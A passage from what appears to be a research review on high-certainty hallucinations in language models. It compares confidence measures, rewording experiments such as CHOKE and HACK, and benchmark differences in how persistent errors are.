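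This compares the average with P(True), the measure that gave the highest share. Token probability alone gave 23.4%, which is lower than any of the combinations. With unranked scores, Llama 3.1 8B was the only model for which a combination gave a lower share on TriviaQA than the best single measure. The result is better with ranked scores, which put the three measures on the same scale before averaging:

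| Model | Lowest share from one measure | Share from all three, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.2% | 12.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.7% | 17.0% |

An average is high only if the measures broadly agree, so between an eighth and a quarter of errors look certain on several measures at once. These are the errors that a better measure is least likely to catch.

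### Whether high-certainty errors resist correction

Xu and colleagues also tested whether high-certainty errors are harder to correct than other errors. They gave three of the smaller models six prompts that allowed or urged them to say "I don't know". With the prompt that only allowed it, Llama 3.1 8B refused 4.3% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had made a high-certainty error and 18.8% of those on which it had made another error. With the prompt that produced the most refusals, the figures were 40.3% and 69.7%. The paper prints the same wording for that prompt and for one that produced 11.7% and 34.9%, so at least one of the two wordings must be misprinted.

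The strict prompt also made the model refuse questions it had answered correctly. It refused 42.3% of all questions, so it refused between about 29% and 44% of those it had got right. It therefore treated its high-certainty errors much like its right answers. This fits the view that the model had no signal that the errors were wrong.

For the fine-tuning test, Xu and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model had got wrong. They varied the share of refusals in the training data from 10% to 90%. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rates on TriviaQA afterwards.

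| Refusals in training data | High-certainty errors refused | Other errors refused | All questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 43.9% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 56.9% |
| 90% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 93.4% |

The gap closes only when the model refuses almost everything. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B show the same pattern. In a third test, the models saw their previous answers and could either revise them or reply "I insist". They insisted more often on high-certainty errors than on other errors.

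These tests show that the scores predict behaviour, but not that high-certainty errors are a separate kind of error. A model that gives nearly all its probability to one answer has little left for "I don't know". The refusal rate could fall smoothly as the score rises, in which case any cut-off would produce two groups with different refusal rates.

Giving a model outside information reduced high-certainty errors more than checking its answers against other models did. When Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B twenty retrieved passages for each question, high-certainty errors fell by 65%, from 7.3% to 2.6% of answers, and other errors fell by 68%, from 21.5% to 6.9%. When the system kept an answer only if at least one of three other models agreed with it, high-certainty errors fell by 41% and other errors by 65%, while accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 58.8%. One would expect the smaller reduction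 in high-certainty errors if models share some of their stable errors.

Xu and colleagues then tried to produce such errors by training a model on facts about invented entities, which it could not have known about before, with wrong answers mixed in. As the share of wrong data grew, high-certainty errors became more common when the wrong answers to a question were all the same, but increased much more slowly or declined when the wrong answers differed. This is direct evidence that consistent misinformation in training can cause high-certainty errors, though only for short, artificial facts learned in fine-tuning.

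### Why stated confidence counts so many errors

A model's stated confidence seems to depend partly on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate the options of multiple-choice questions, presenting an answer either as the model's own or as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, models gave a confidence close to 0 when the answer was presented as the user's and up to 60% when it was presented as their own. The distribution of confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers.

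*Same Answer, Different Confidence* found a similar weakness when models weren't told who wrote the answer. On average, they gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a wrong answer from another model. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the reference answer. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models from several families also gave high confidence to wrong answers when asked with the standard prompt of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Their confidence was close to zero only when they had already refused or said that they didn't know, so the score added little information beyond the answer itself.

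The wording of ordinary answers is no better a guide to whether they are correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "possibly" or "I think". Models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong. Hedges distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

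Many wrong answers that sound certain change when the model is sampled again. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, with how much doubt a second model found in their wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on an open version of Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA. The researchers also found a large group of wrong answers that varied from sample to sample but expressed no doubt. These answers would count as high-certainty if judged by wording but low-certainty if judged by agreement between samples. Xu and colleagues' table shows the same pattern for the small models.

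Ji and colleagues also changed the wording of Llama's answers by shifting the model's internal state in a direction associated with expressed doubt. Averaged over the three question sets, wrong answers without a hedge fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses. Right answers fell only from 48.5% to 46.4%, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Part of a model's apparent certainty is therefore a matter of style, which developers can change with little effect on how many questions it gets right.

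### Token probability in later studies

Later studies mostly report average probabilities, or how well a score separates right from wrong answers, rather than the share of errors in each probability band. Comparing bands between studies would also be risky, because the same wrong answer could fall in a low band in one study and a high band in another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The main tests covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion.

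Even with a fixed set-up, token-level scores for right and wrong answers overlap heavily. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared the entropy of tokens in right and wrong answers for ten models, including GPT-4.1, on eight question sets. The largest gap between the two distributions had a median of 0.10, so in a typical case the fraction of tokens below any entropy cut-off differs by at most ten percentage points between right and wrong answers. Many of these tokens are words like "the" that carry no facts, which may hide a larger difference in the words that do. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't identify a hallucination that a model produces with high probability.

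The measures also disagree for models that write out long reasoning before answering. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored each step of the reasoning in three ways: from token probabilities combined with internal states, from how sharply the token probabilities peaked, and from resampling the step ten times. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got only 6.3% of questions right on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, but its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73 on the three scores. Its wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.63, even if every right answer scored the maximum of 1. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, was more confident than the 8B model by the first score and less confident by the second. These scores measure confidence in the reasoning steps, and a model can be sure of each step without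 being sure of the final answer.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts errors by confidence band for models that judge whether a text contains a hallucination. One model, clef, made only 10% of its errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, made more errors in the highest confidence band than in any other, and also more correct decisions. These are errors in judging a text, so they can't be used to estimate errors in answering factual questions, but they show that high-certainty errors are not limited to small or old models.

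Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on size in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, which examines the first token of short answers in models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They selected errors in which the model gave at least 20% probability to first tokens that fit the right answer but picked one that did not. In models trained to follow instructions, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In base models, which lack this training, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. The increase with size therefore seems to come from instruction training.

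These numbers are a limited measure of how common high-certainty errors are, because the study selected only cases where the right answer had at least 20% of the probability. The wrong token could therefore have at most 80%, which excludes the most certain errors. The selected cases were also only 3% to 10% of each instruction-trained model's errors. Some may not be errors, because the method marks an answer wrong unless it contains a listed form of the reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B scored only 36.4% on TriviaQA and Natural Questions combined, while Xu and colleagues measured 75.2% on TriviaQA and 50.6% on Natural Questions.

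Yeom and colleagues also counted errors in which the right answer's first tokens had at least 20% probability, including those where the model began correctly and then went wrong. The share of such errors rose from 16% in the smallest models to 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. Many of them are weak evidence that the model knew the answer, since a model that writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith" gets credit for "Adam". But in some, the model may well have been able to give the right answer, though a certainty score alone isn't enough to tell.

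## Experiments that reword questions to test what the model knows

A wrong answer is a known-answer error if the same model answers the same question correctly in other circumstances. To find such errors, researchers change the text around a question and see whether the answer changes. Simhi and colleagues start from questions that a model answers correctly every time, and look for harmless changes to the prompt that make it answer wrongly with high certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* works in the opposite direction, taking questions that a model got wrong and looking for any rewording that brings out the right answer. The two studies require very different amounts of evidence before counting a model as knowing an answer, which explains much of the gap between their figures.

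### From reliable right answers to certain errors

Simhi and colleagues published their experiment in February 2025 and named the errors CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". That October, Simhi and a larger team extended the work in *HACK*. Both papers use questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to test Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each as a base model and in a version trained to follow instructions.

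*HACK* first tests which answers the model knows. The model sees three solved examples and answers each question six times, once at temperature zero and five times at a temperature of 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer if all six attempts match the reference answer exactly, and as not knowing it if none does. The three base models knew 65% to 67% of the answers on TriviaQA and 31% to 35% on Natural Questions. They did not know 29% to 32% on TriviaQA and 60% to 64% on Natural Questions. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between, so a slightly looser rule would have produced much the same groups.

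The groups also changed little when the team varied the temperature, the number of attempts, the length of the answers and the choice of solved examples. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, two such setups gave the same label 92% to 94% of the time on average. Agreement fell to about 80% when one setup had no solved examples.

The next step is to put text in front of a known question without changing the question itself. Simhi and colleagues used two such openings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a story with deliberate spelling mistakes introduces two students, Alice and Bob, and says that Bob will try his best but only needs to pass a test. *HACK* has a "realistic" set of 56 prompts: the Alice and Bob story, four requests for help, one careful instruction to answer factually, and 50 paraphrases of that instruction. Human raters found these prompts more neutral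 than jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *HACK* also tests ten prompts that demand truthfulness and ten in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother.

This table gives the percentage of known questions that each base model got wrong after the change. The "realistic" column uses ten of the 56 prompts.

| Model | Question set | Realistic | Demand for truth | Character voice | Alice and Bob |
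|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

In every row, the models made at least as many errors after a demand for truthfulness as after the realistic prompts. In one example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal during the knowledge test, but named the Arctic fox after a sentence asking for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

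Some of these errors may come from having fewer solved examples in the prompt, rather than from the added text. The reworded prompts contain one example, whereas the knowledge test has three, and the labels depended noticeably on whether there were any examples at all.

### How the cut-off works

The last step separates certain errors from uncertain ones. Simhi and colleagues use three certainty measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the probability of the runner-up, and semantic entropy. For each measure they look for the cut-off T* that best separates right answers from wrong ones:

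T* = the value of t that minimises (number of wrong answers above t) + (number of right answers below t)

A known-answer error counts as certain if its certainty is above T* (for semantic entropy, if the entropy is below the cut-off).

The result depends on how many right and wrong answers go into the formula. Suppose that, after a change of prompt, a model gets 1,000 known questions right and 50 wrong, with these invented first-token probabilities:

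| First-token probability | All 1,000 right answers | All 50 wrong answers | 50 right answers drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 900 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 80 | 15 | 4 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 1 |

With all the answers included, a cut-off of 0.5 puts 45 answers on the wrong side (25 wrong answers above it and 20 right answers below). A cut-off of 0.8 misplaces 110, most of them right answers. So T* is 0.5, and half of the errors count as certain. When only 50 right answers are included, a cut-off of 0.5 misplaces 26 answers and 0.8 misplaces 15, so T* rises to 0.8 and only 20% of the errors count as certain.

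Simhi and colleagues fit T* on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In their first trials, the natural mix gave lower cut-offs, so more errors counted as certain, and using it would have left them open to the objection that the mix inflated the count. Balancing makes the count conservative in this respect.

A balanced T* can still be low. For the base Mistral model with the child's prompt, T* was 0.5 for first-token probability, so an error that began with a 55% token counted as certain. T* depends on where a given model's right and wrong answers divide, so the share of errors above it reflects how much the two groups overlap and is a poor measure of certainty in the everyday sense.

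Marking also affects the count, because a study will probably record a high-certainty error when a model gives the right answer in words missing from the reference list. Simhi and colleagues used strict rules to remove 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, such as answers that contained a synonym of the reference answer. For *HACK*, the team checked 40 apparent errors by hand and found one that was essentially correct.

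### What share of known-answer errors are certain

Simhi and colleagues found that 10% to 40% of known-answer errors were above T*, depending on the model, the measure and the question set. *HACK* reports a range of 9% to 43%. The next table shows some of its results for the base version of Mistral and the three instruction-tuned models, averaged over seven groups of realistic prompts.

| Certainty measure | Question set | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned |
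|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 30.1% | 28.7% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 14.9% | 20.7% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% |

Measuring certainty by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens gives almost the same figures as using the probability of the most likely token alone. For base Mistral, the gap gives 18.1% on TriviaQA and 42.1% on Natural Questions.

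Instruction training raises the probabilities that models give to their wrong answers. About 20% of base Mistral's known-answer errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9. The share above T* does not rise consistently. Measured by first-token probability, it rises on TriviaQA (17.6% to 22.4%) but falls on Natural Questions (39.6% to 28.7%), probably because training also raises the scores of right answers, and T* moves up with them. Measured by semantic entropy, the share rises on both question sets. A developer who relies on a fixed cut-off such as 0.9 would therefore accept many more of these errors after instruction training, but it is less clear that training makes the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

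In the one available comparison of model sizes, Gemma 2 27B was about as certain as the 9B model when it gave wrong answers to questions whose answers it knew, and in some cases slightly more certain.

The semantic entropy figures need some caution, because both papers print the unweighted average of −log p(c) instead of the standard formula. If ten samples split nine to one, the standard formula gives 0.33 and the printed one gives 1.20. If they split five to five, both give 0.69. The printed formula wrongly rates the nine-to-one split as less certain than the even split. If the researchers used the printed formula, they could have missed errors on which nearly all the samples agreed.

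The range of 9% to 43% covers only errors on questions the model knew, which are uncommon. Base Mistral got 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew wrong after a realistic prompt, and 17.6% of those errors were certain by first-token probability. High-certainty errors therefore occurred on about 0.9% of the known questions, or 0.6% of all questions. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives 3.6% of known questions and 1.1% of all questions. The 0.6% for TriviaQA is far below the 14.6% of answers that Xu and colleagues counted for a Mistral 7B model by token probability. Their cut-off and prompts differ, but such a wide gap suggests that most high-certainty errors arise on questions that the model does not answer correctly in a test like this one.

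Simhi and colleagues left those other errors out on purpose. A model that has learned a falsehood can be expected to be certain of it, and they wanted cases that this doesn't explain. As a result, neither of their papers estimates how often models are certain and wrong overall.

### Whether the certain errors are chance results

Any collection of errors will include some with high certainty scores, and these might be accidents of one prompt. To test this, *HACK* compared the high-certainty known-answer errors that a model made under different groups of prompts. It measured their overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. As a baseline, the team drew random sets of known-answer errors of the same size 10,000 times.

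| Measure (Natural Questions, six models) | Similarity of certain errors | Similarity of random errors |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 26% to 41% | 5% to 14% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% to 27% | 4% to 10% |

For every model, the similarity among high-certainty errors was at least twice that among random errors, and usually at least three times. Simhi and colleagues had found the same pattern with only two prompts, though in their weakest case the similarity was 7%, compared with 3% for random errors.

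These results rule out pure chance as the explanation for high-certainty errors, since the same questions tend to produce them under different prompts. They give less support to both papers' claim that these errors are a distinct group. A model's certainty about a question probably changes only slightly from one prompt to the next, so any set of errors selected by certainty, even the least certain ones, would overlap across prompts more than a random set would.

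If two prompts produce equally many certain errors, a similarity of 26% means that 41% of the errors under one prompt recur under the other, and a similarity of 41% means that 58% do. So in most of the models, more than half of the certain known-answer errors either disappeared or became less certain when the prompt changed.

These errors vary more between models than between types of prompt. *HACK* compared the errors that two models made on questions both knew the answers to, whether or not the models were certain. The similarity between models was only 9% to 16%, compared with 29% to 47% for one model under two types of prompt. Tan and colleagues found a similarly low overlap when they counted unanimous errors, but they did not test whether the models knew the answers.

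### From wrong answers back to right ones

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) starts with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B did not answer correctly. The researchers tried to get the right answer out of the same model without giving it new information or retraining it.

The researchers varied the wording of each question, the instructions, and the decoding settings, which are the rules for picking each token. A generative AI tool wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, and the researchers checked that these had the same meaning and contained no hints. They used three versions of the instructions, all of which asked for the answer only. One of the five decoding settings always took the most likely token. The other four sampled at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 from the likeliest tokens that together hold 80% or 95% of the probability. This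 gave 450 combinations per question.

Each question then gets one of three labels. It is a "semantic illusion" if any combination produced the right answer. If none did, it is a "confabulation", unless the model voiced doubt at least once, in which case the label is "expressed uncertainty". The researchers repeated the exercise with a fourth instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases per question, the proportions were:

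| Instructions | Right at least once | Never right, no doubt voiced | Never right, doubt voiced at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also allowing "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The proportion of questions that the models never got right hardly changed (38% and 36%), but the models voiced doubt at least once about more of them. Most of this shift could come from occasional refusals, because a single "I don't know" moves a question out of the "confabulation" column, and ten paraphrases give the model at least ten chances to say it. In Xu and colleagues' test, which counted refusals in single answers, the same permission rarely made Llama 3.1 8B refuse the questions on which it had made a high-certainty error. A user who asks once will therefore see far more unhedged wrong answers than one would expect from the 4% figure.

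The study calls an error confident if the model voices no doubt, without measuring its certainty, so even an answer that changes with every sample counts as confident if it contains no hedge. The proportions in the table are therefore not shares of high-certainty hallucinations as other studies count them. The formal definition of a semantic illusion is looser still. It requires only that the first attempt was not correct and a later one was, so even a first reply of "I don't know" would qualify.

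The researchers checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away by comparing how probable the reference answer was after the paraphrase and after the original question. The difference centred on zero, both for questions that the models sometimes got right and for those they never did. They also checked whether the labels would change with more attempts. Labels from about ten paraphrases already agreed well with those from all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Across decoding settings, Llama's exact wording was the same only 34% of the time, but the label was the same 85% of the time.

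More attempts can only move a question from "never right" to "sometimes right", so the researchers treat the 36% as an upper limit on the share of errors for which the model cannot produce the right answer.

### What counts as knowing an answer

The two designs seem to give different estimates of how common known-answer errors are. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* recovered the right answer for 62% of the errors it started from, but in *HACK*, known-answer errors are a small minority of errors. Of every 100 TriviaQA questions, base Mistral knew the answers to about 65 and got about 3 of those wrong after a realistic prompt. It never got another 32 right in the knowledge test. If those 32 stay wrong after the change of prompt, known-answer errors make up about 9% of its errors. The same calculation gives 8% to 10% for the three models on TriviaQA and 4% to 5% on Natural Questions.

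Most of the difference comes from how many right answers each study requires before it counts the model as knowing the answer. *HACK* requires six out of six, while the other study requires only one among all the attempts. The typical question that passed the second test got a right answer in 17% of attempts for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model that answers correctly 15% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about an 80% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten attempts, but only about one chance in 90,000 of getting six out of six.

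Neither standard is obviously correct. A model that answers correctly six times and then wrongly after a polite request for help surely has the answer in some usable form, while a model that is right once in seven attempts may have learned the fact poorly or may be guessing among a few plausible candidates. A model that knows nothing about a certain ocean trench would probably name the right ocean in some of its attempts. The 62% therefore probably includes a good number of lucky guesses, and the researchers describe the labels as diagnostics rather than properties of the model.

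However, the stricter test will miss some knowledge, because a model may encode a fact and still fail to state it in every attempt, as *HACK* acknowledges. The stricter test also selects a largely separate set of questions. *HACK* uses only questions that the model answers correctly under a plain prompt, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses only questions that the model did not get right at first. *HACK* therefore measures how easily a model can be led away from a secure right answer, rather than from a wrong one as in the other study.

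### What the experiments suggest about causes

*HACK* treats certain known-answer errors as a mismatch between what the model has stored and what it writes. Its main evidence comes from steering, or changing a model's internal state while it writes. The team computed the average internal state for wrong answers and for right ones, then shifted the model's state along the difference between them at the 48 places in the network where the two differed most clearly. Steering adds no new facts, so it should work only when the model already has the answer.

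On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the known-answer errors, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never got right. The gap was at least 6 percentage points for every model and type of prompt. This is fairly good evidence that the knowledge test separates two situations. It is weaker evidence about how known-answer errors arise, because about 80% or more of them remained after steering. The team notes that it provoked the errors to study them, and that errors in ordinary use may have other triggers. The team leaves the cause of the high certainty to future research.

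*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* proposes a different cause for each of its labels. It takes the term "semantic illusion" from psychology. When people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Similarly, the words of a prompt might make a wrong answer seem to fit, even when the model could give the right one. For errors that never go away, the paper's hypothesis is that the model never learned the fact or cannot retrieve it.

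If that is right, supplying outside information should help with those errors and rewording should not. In the study, methods that add outside information corrected about 20% of them, and other methods corrected almost none. This fits the hypothesis, but about 80% of the errors remained. The researchers suggest that the added information may often not have been what the model lacked.

The newer paper calls these errors "confabulations", which can cause confusion because Farquhar and colleagues had already used the term for wrong answers that change from run to run. In the newer paper, a confabulation is an error that persists whatever the seed, temperature or wording. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The newer usage follows the clinical term, which describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false stories they believe.

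The two meanings of "confabulation" are nearly opposite, but they overlap when a model gives a different wrong answer every time and never the right one. If another sample sometimes gives the right answer, the error is a confabulation only in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. If the model repeats a common misconception whatever the wording, the error is a confabulation only in the newer paper's sense. Readers need to know which meaning applies when a detector is described as good or bad at catching confabulations.

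### Larger models and answers they nearly gave

The rewording experiments used models of at most 27 billion parameters, so they show little about how size affects known-answer errors. Yeom and colleagues cover more sizes but use a weaker test of knowledge, which a model passes if it gives at least 20% probability to first tokens that fit the right answer. Sampled at a temperature of 1, such a model would begin its answer correctly at least one time in five. This standard is much closer to that of *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which requires one right answer, than to that of *HACK*, which requires six out of six.

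As models get larger, errors of this kind grow in number as well as in share. Each model answered 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions:

| Instruction-tuned model | All errors | Errors with at least 20% on the right answer's first tokens | Of these, errors that began with a wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 | 114 |
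| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 | 170 |

From the smallest to the largest model in both families, total errors fall by about a third, while errors with a partly available answer rise by more than 70%. These errors go from about 14% to 26% of all answers. Errors that began with a wrong token also rise, but only from about 3% of answers to between 4% and 6%. Yeom and colleagues report that the upward trend holds for any cut-off between 10% and 40%.

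The cause of these errors seems to change with model size. Small models often miss the right answer because its probability is split among several spellings. In one example, where the reference answer was St Basil's Cathedral, the model gave 24% to "Saint", 13% to "C" and 12% to "St". With other forms, the total was about 50%. But the most likely single token was "Mos", with 31%, so the model began to write something else. A program that added up the probabilities of these spellings before choosing would have started correctly.

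When the largest instruction-tuned models answer wrongly, one spelling holds almost all of the right answer's probability, but a wrong token has more. On average, the wrong token was 1.45 times as probable as all spellings of the right answer combined in Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.65 times in Qwen2.5 72B. In the smallest model of each family, the ratio was 1.13. Large models' errors would therefore be harder to fix by adding up the probabilities of different spellings, and they would look more certain on any measure based on token probability.

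The evidence is weaker for a growth in errors that begin correctly and then go wrong. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% to 83% of these errors also had a fitting second token, and the model was almost certain of it. Some could be right answers that the marking rule rejected, since those would begin the same way. Yeom and colleagues also give "George Washington Carver" as an example of an error where the right answer is "George Washington", although their rule should have accepted a response that contains the reference answer.

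## How the share differs between subjects and benchmarks

Most of the figures so far come from trivia and questions people typed into a search engine. Other kinds of question can give very different figures, even for the same model. The widest comparison is in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026), which tests whether a model's wrong answers persist after small changes to the prompt.

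### Errors that survive a change of prompt

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models from 2021 to 2024, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In most of their tests, software computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, adjusts it for length and picks the most probable option. This involves no random sampling, so a model's choice changes only when the prompt does.

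Each of their three main benchmarks needed a different kind of change to its prompts. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each preceded by the same six solved examples, and the researchers put these examples in 50 different orders. Med-HALT has medical questions with the answer options in the prompt, and the researchers shuffled the options 20 times. In Wiki-FACTOR, the model picks the true continuation of a passage from Wikipedia. A paraphrasing program rewrote each passage 10 times, and nobody checked that the new versions kept the meaning.

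For each question, they computed the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice, and set a cut-off of 0.8. With 10, 20 or 50 prompts, a model reaches the cut-off if it makes the same choice under at least 90% of them. If that choice is wrong, the question counts as a persistent error, which they call "prompt-agnostic". Questions below the cut-off count as randomness, even if the model gets them right with the benchmark's standard prompt. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models were right about 25% to 30% of the time but persistently right on 15% to 20% of the questions.

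One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman whose doctors test her for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version both got it wrong, and the two errors count the same in an ordinary accuracy score. But when the answer options were reordered, the base model changed its answer, while the instruction-tuned model kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

### TruthfulQA, Wiki-FACTOR and Med-HALT

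Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent and that errors on Med-HALT varied far more. They placed Wiki-FACTOR between the two.

Two of their published numbers set a minimum for how often each model chose the same wrong option under all 20 prompts: its average accuracy, and the percentage of questions on which its choice changed at least once. Llama 3 8B averaged 40.1% on Med-HALT and changed its choice on 48.3% of the questions, so it never changed on 51.7%. It can't have been right every time on more than 40.1%, because questions it always got right count in full towards its average accuracy. It therefore chose the same wrong option every time on at least 11.7% of the questions, which is 19% of its errors.

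The table gives this minimum for seven of the models, as a share of errors. The figure in brackets is the percentage of questions on which the choice changed.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 71% (23%) | 23% (42%) | 26% (52%) |
| Pythia 12B | 75% (20%) | 32% (39%) | 30% (50%) |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 76% (18%) | 43% (37%) | 21% (56%) |
| OPT 30B | 70% (23%) | 27% (41%) | 30% (50%) |
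| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67% (22%) | 5% (47%) | 7% (61%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% (18%) | 15% (40%) | 19% (48%) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72% (17%) | 18% (42%) | 53% (31%) |

Across all 16 models, the minimum share is between 67% and 82% on TruthfulQA, between 5% and 45% on Wiki-FACTOR and between 0% and 53% on Med-HALT. The true shares are probably higher, especially at a cut-off of 0.8, which allows a few changes. The same arithmetic also gives a maximum share for errors that never change. In five of the seven models, the maximum on Med-HALT is below the minimum on TruthfulQA, though only just for OPT 30B, so the share in those models is lower on Med-HALT. The limits are too loose to show whether the share on Wiki-FACTOR is higher or lower than on Med-HALT.

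Part of the gap may come from the format. On Med-HALT the model answers with the label of an option, so a model that favours one label will change its answer whenever the options are reordered. On TruthfulQA the options never appear in the prompt, and reordering the solved examples is a milder change. TruthfulQA's 50 prompts gave the models more chances to change their answers than Med-HALT's 20, yet their answers changed on only 14% to 23% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 31% to 70% on Med-HALT.

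The Med-HALT errors that Ganesh and colleagues show look like guesses. Many of the questions on which Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer were numerical. It chose one, two, three and four under different prompts when asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth. But it was much more stable on Med-HALT than its base version, and at least 53% of its errors never changed. Instruction training doesn't always have this effect, since the chat versions of Llama 2 changed their answers slightly more often than the base versions did.

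Persistent errors can also have causes other than misconceptions. On FEVER, a set of claims that the model has to judge, BLOOM 7.1B was right on 50.0% of the claims and changed its verdict on only 0.6%. At least 99% of its errors were therefore persistent, most likely because it gave nearly every claim the same verdict. GPT-J 6B, by contrast, changed its verdict at least once on every claim in TrueFalse, a similar set. Ganesh and colleagues describe the results on these sets as volatile and leave the cause to future work.

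### Retrieval can make a stable error unstable

Ganesh and colleagues also gave the models passages retrieved from Wikipedia, on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER. Errors became rarer overall, but many questions that had produced a persistent error now produced varying answers. Without retrieval, for example, Llama 3 8B Instruct nearly always chose the statement that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992, when the right year was 1989. With retrieval, it chose the right answer only when the paraphrase led the search program to the right document, and the chance that two prompts gave the same choice fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

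For this model on Wiki-FACTOR, the search program returned different documents for different paraphrases of the same question on 45% of the questions with persistent errors and 73% of those with varying answers. Some errors that look like guesses in a system with retrieval may therefore be stable errors that the model corrects only when the search returns the right document.

### Why TruthfulQA's errors are so stable

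Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2022 to measure how much models repeat human falsehoods. It contains questions that people often get wrong, with right and wrong answers to each. Cho and colleagues say the questions were chosen to elicit confident wrong answers.

When asked who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, Llama 3 8B Instruct persistently chose Rosa Parks. The reference answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier but is much less famous. Web text used to train a model will have contained the Parks version far more often.

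TruthfulQA's selection of questions raises the share of persistent errors because it leaves out most of the obscure facts on which a model would guess and keeps questions with a popular wrong answer that the model can repeat. A high share on TruthfulQA is therefore good evidence that models consistently repeat popular falsehoods, but a poor estimate of the share of errors that are persistent in everyday use, where people also ask about birthdays, small towns and minor officials.

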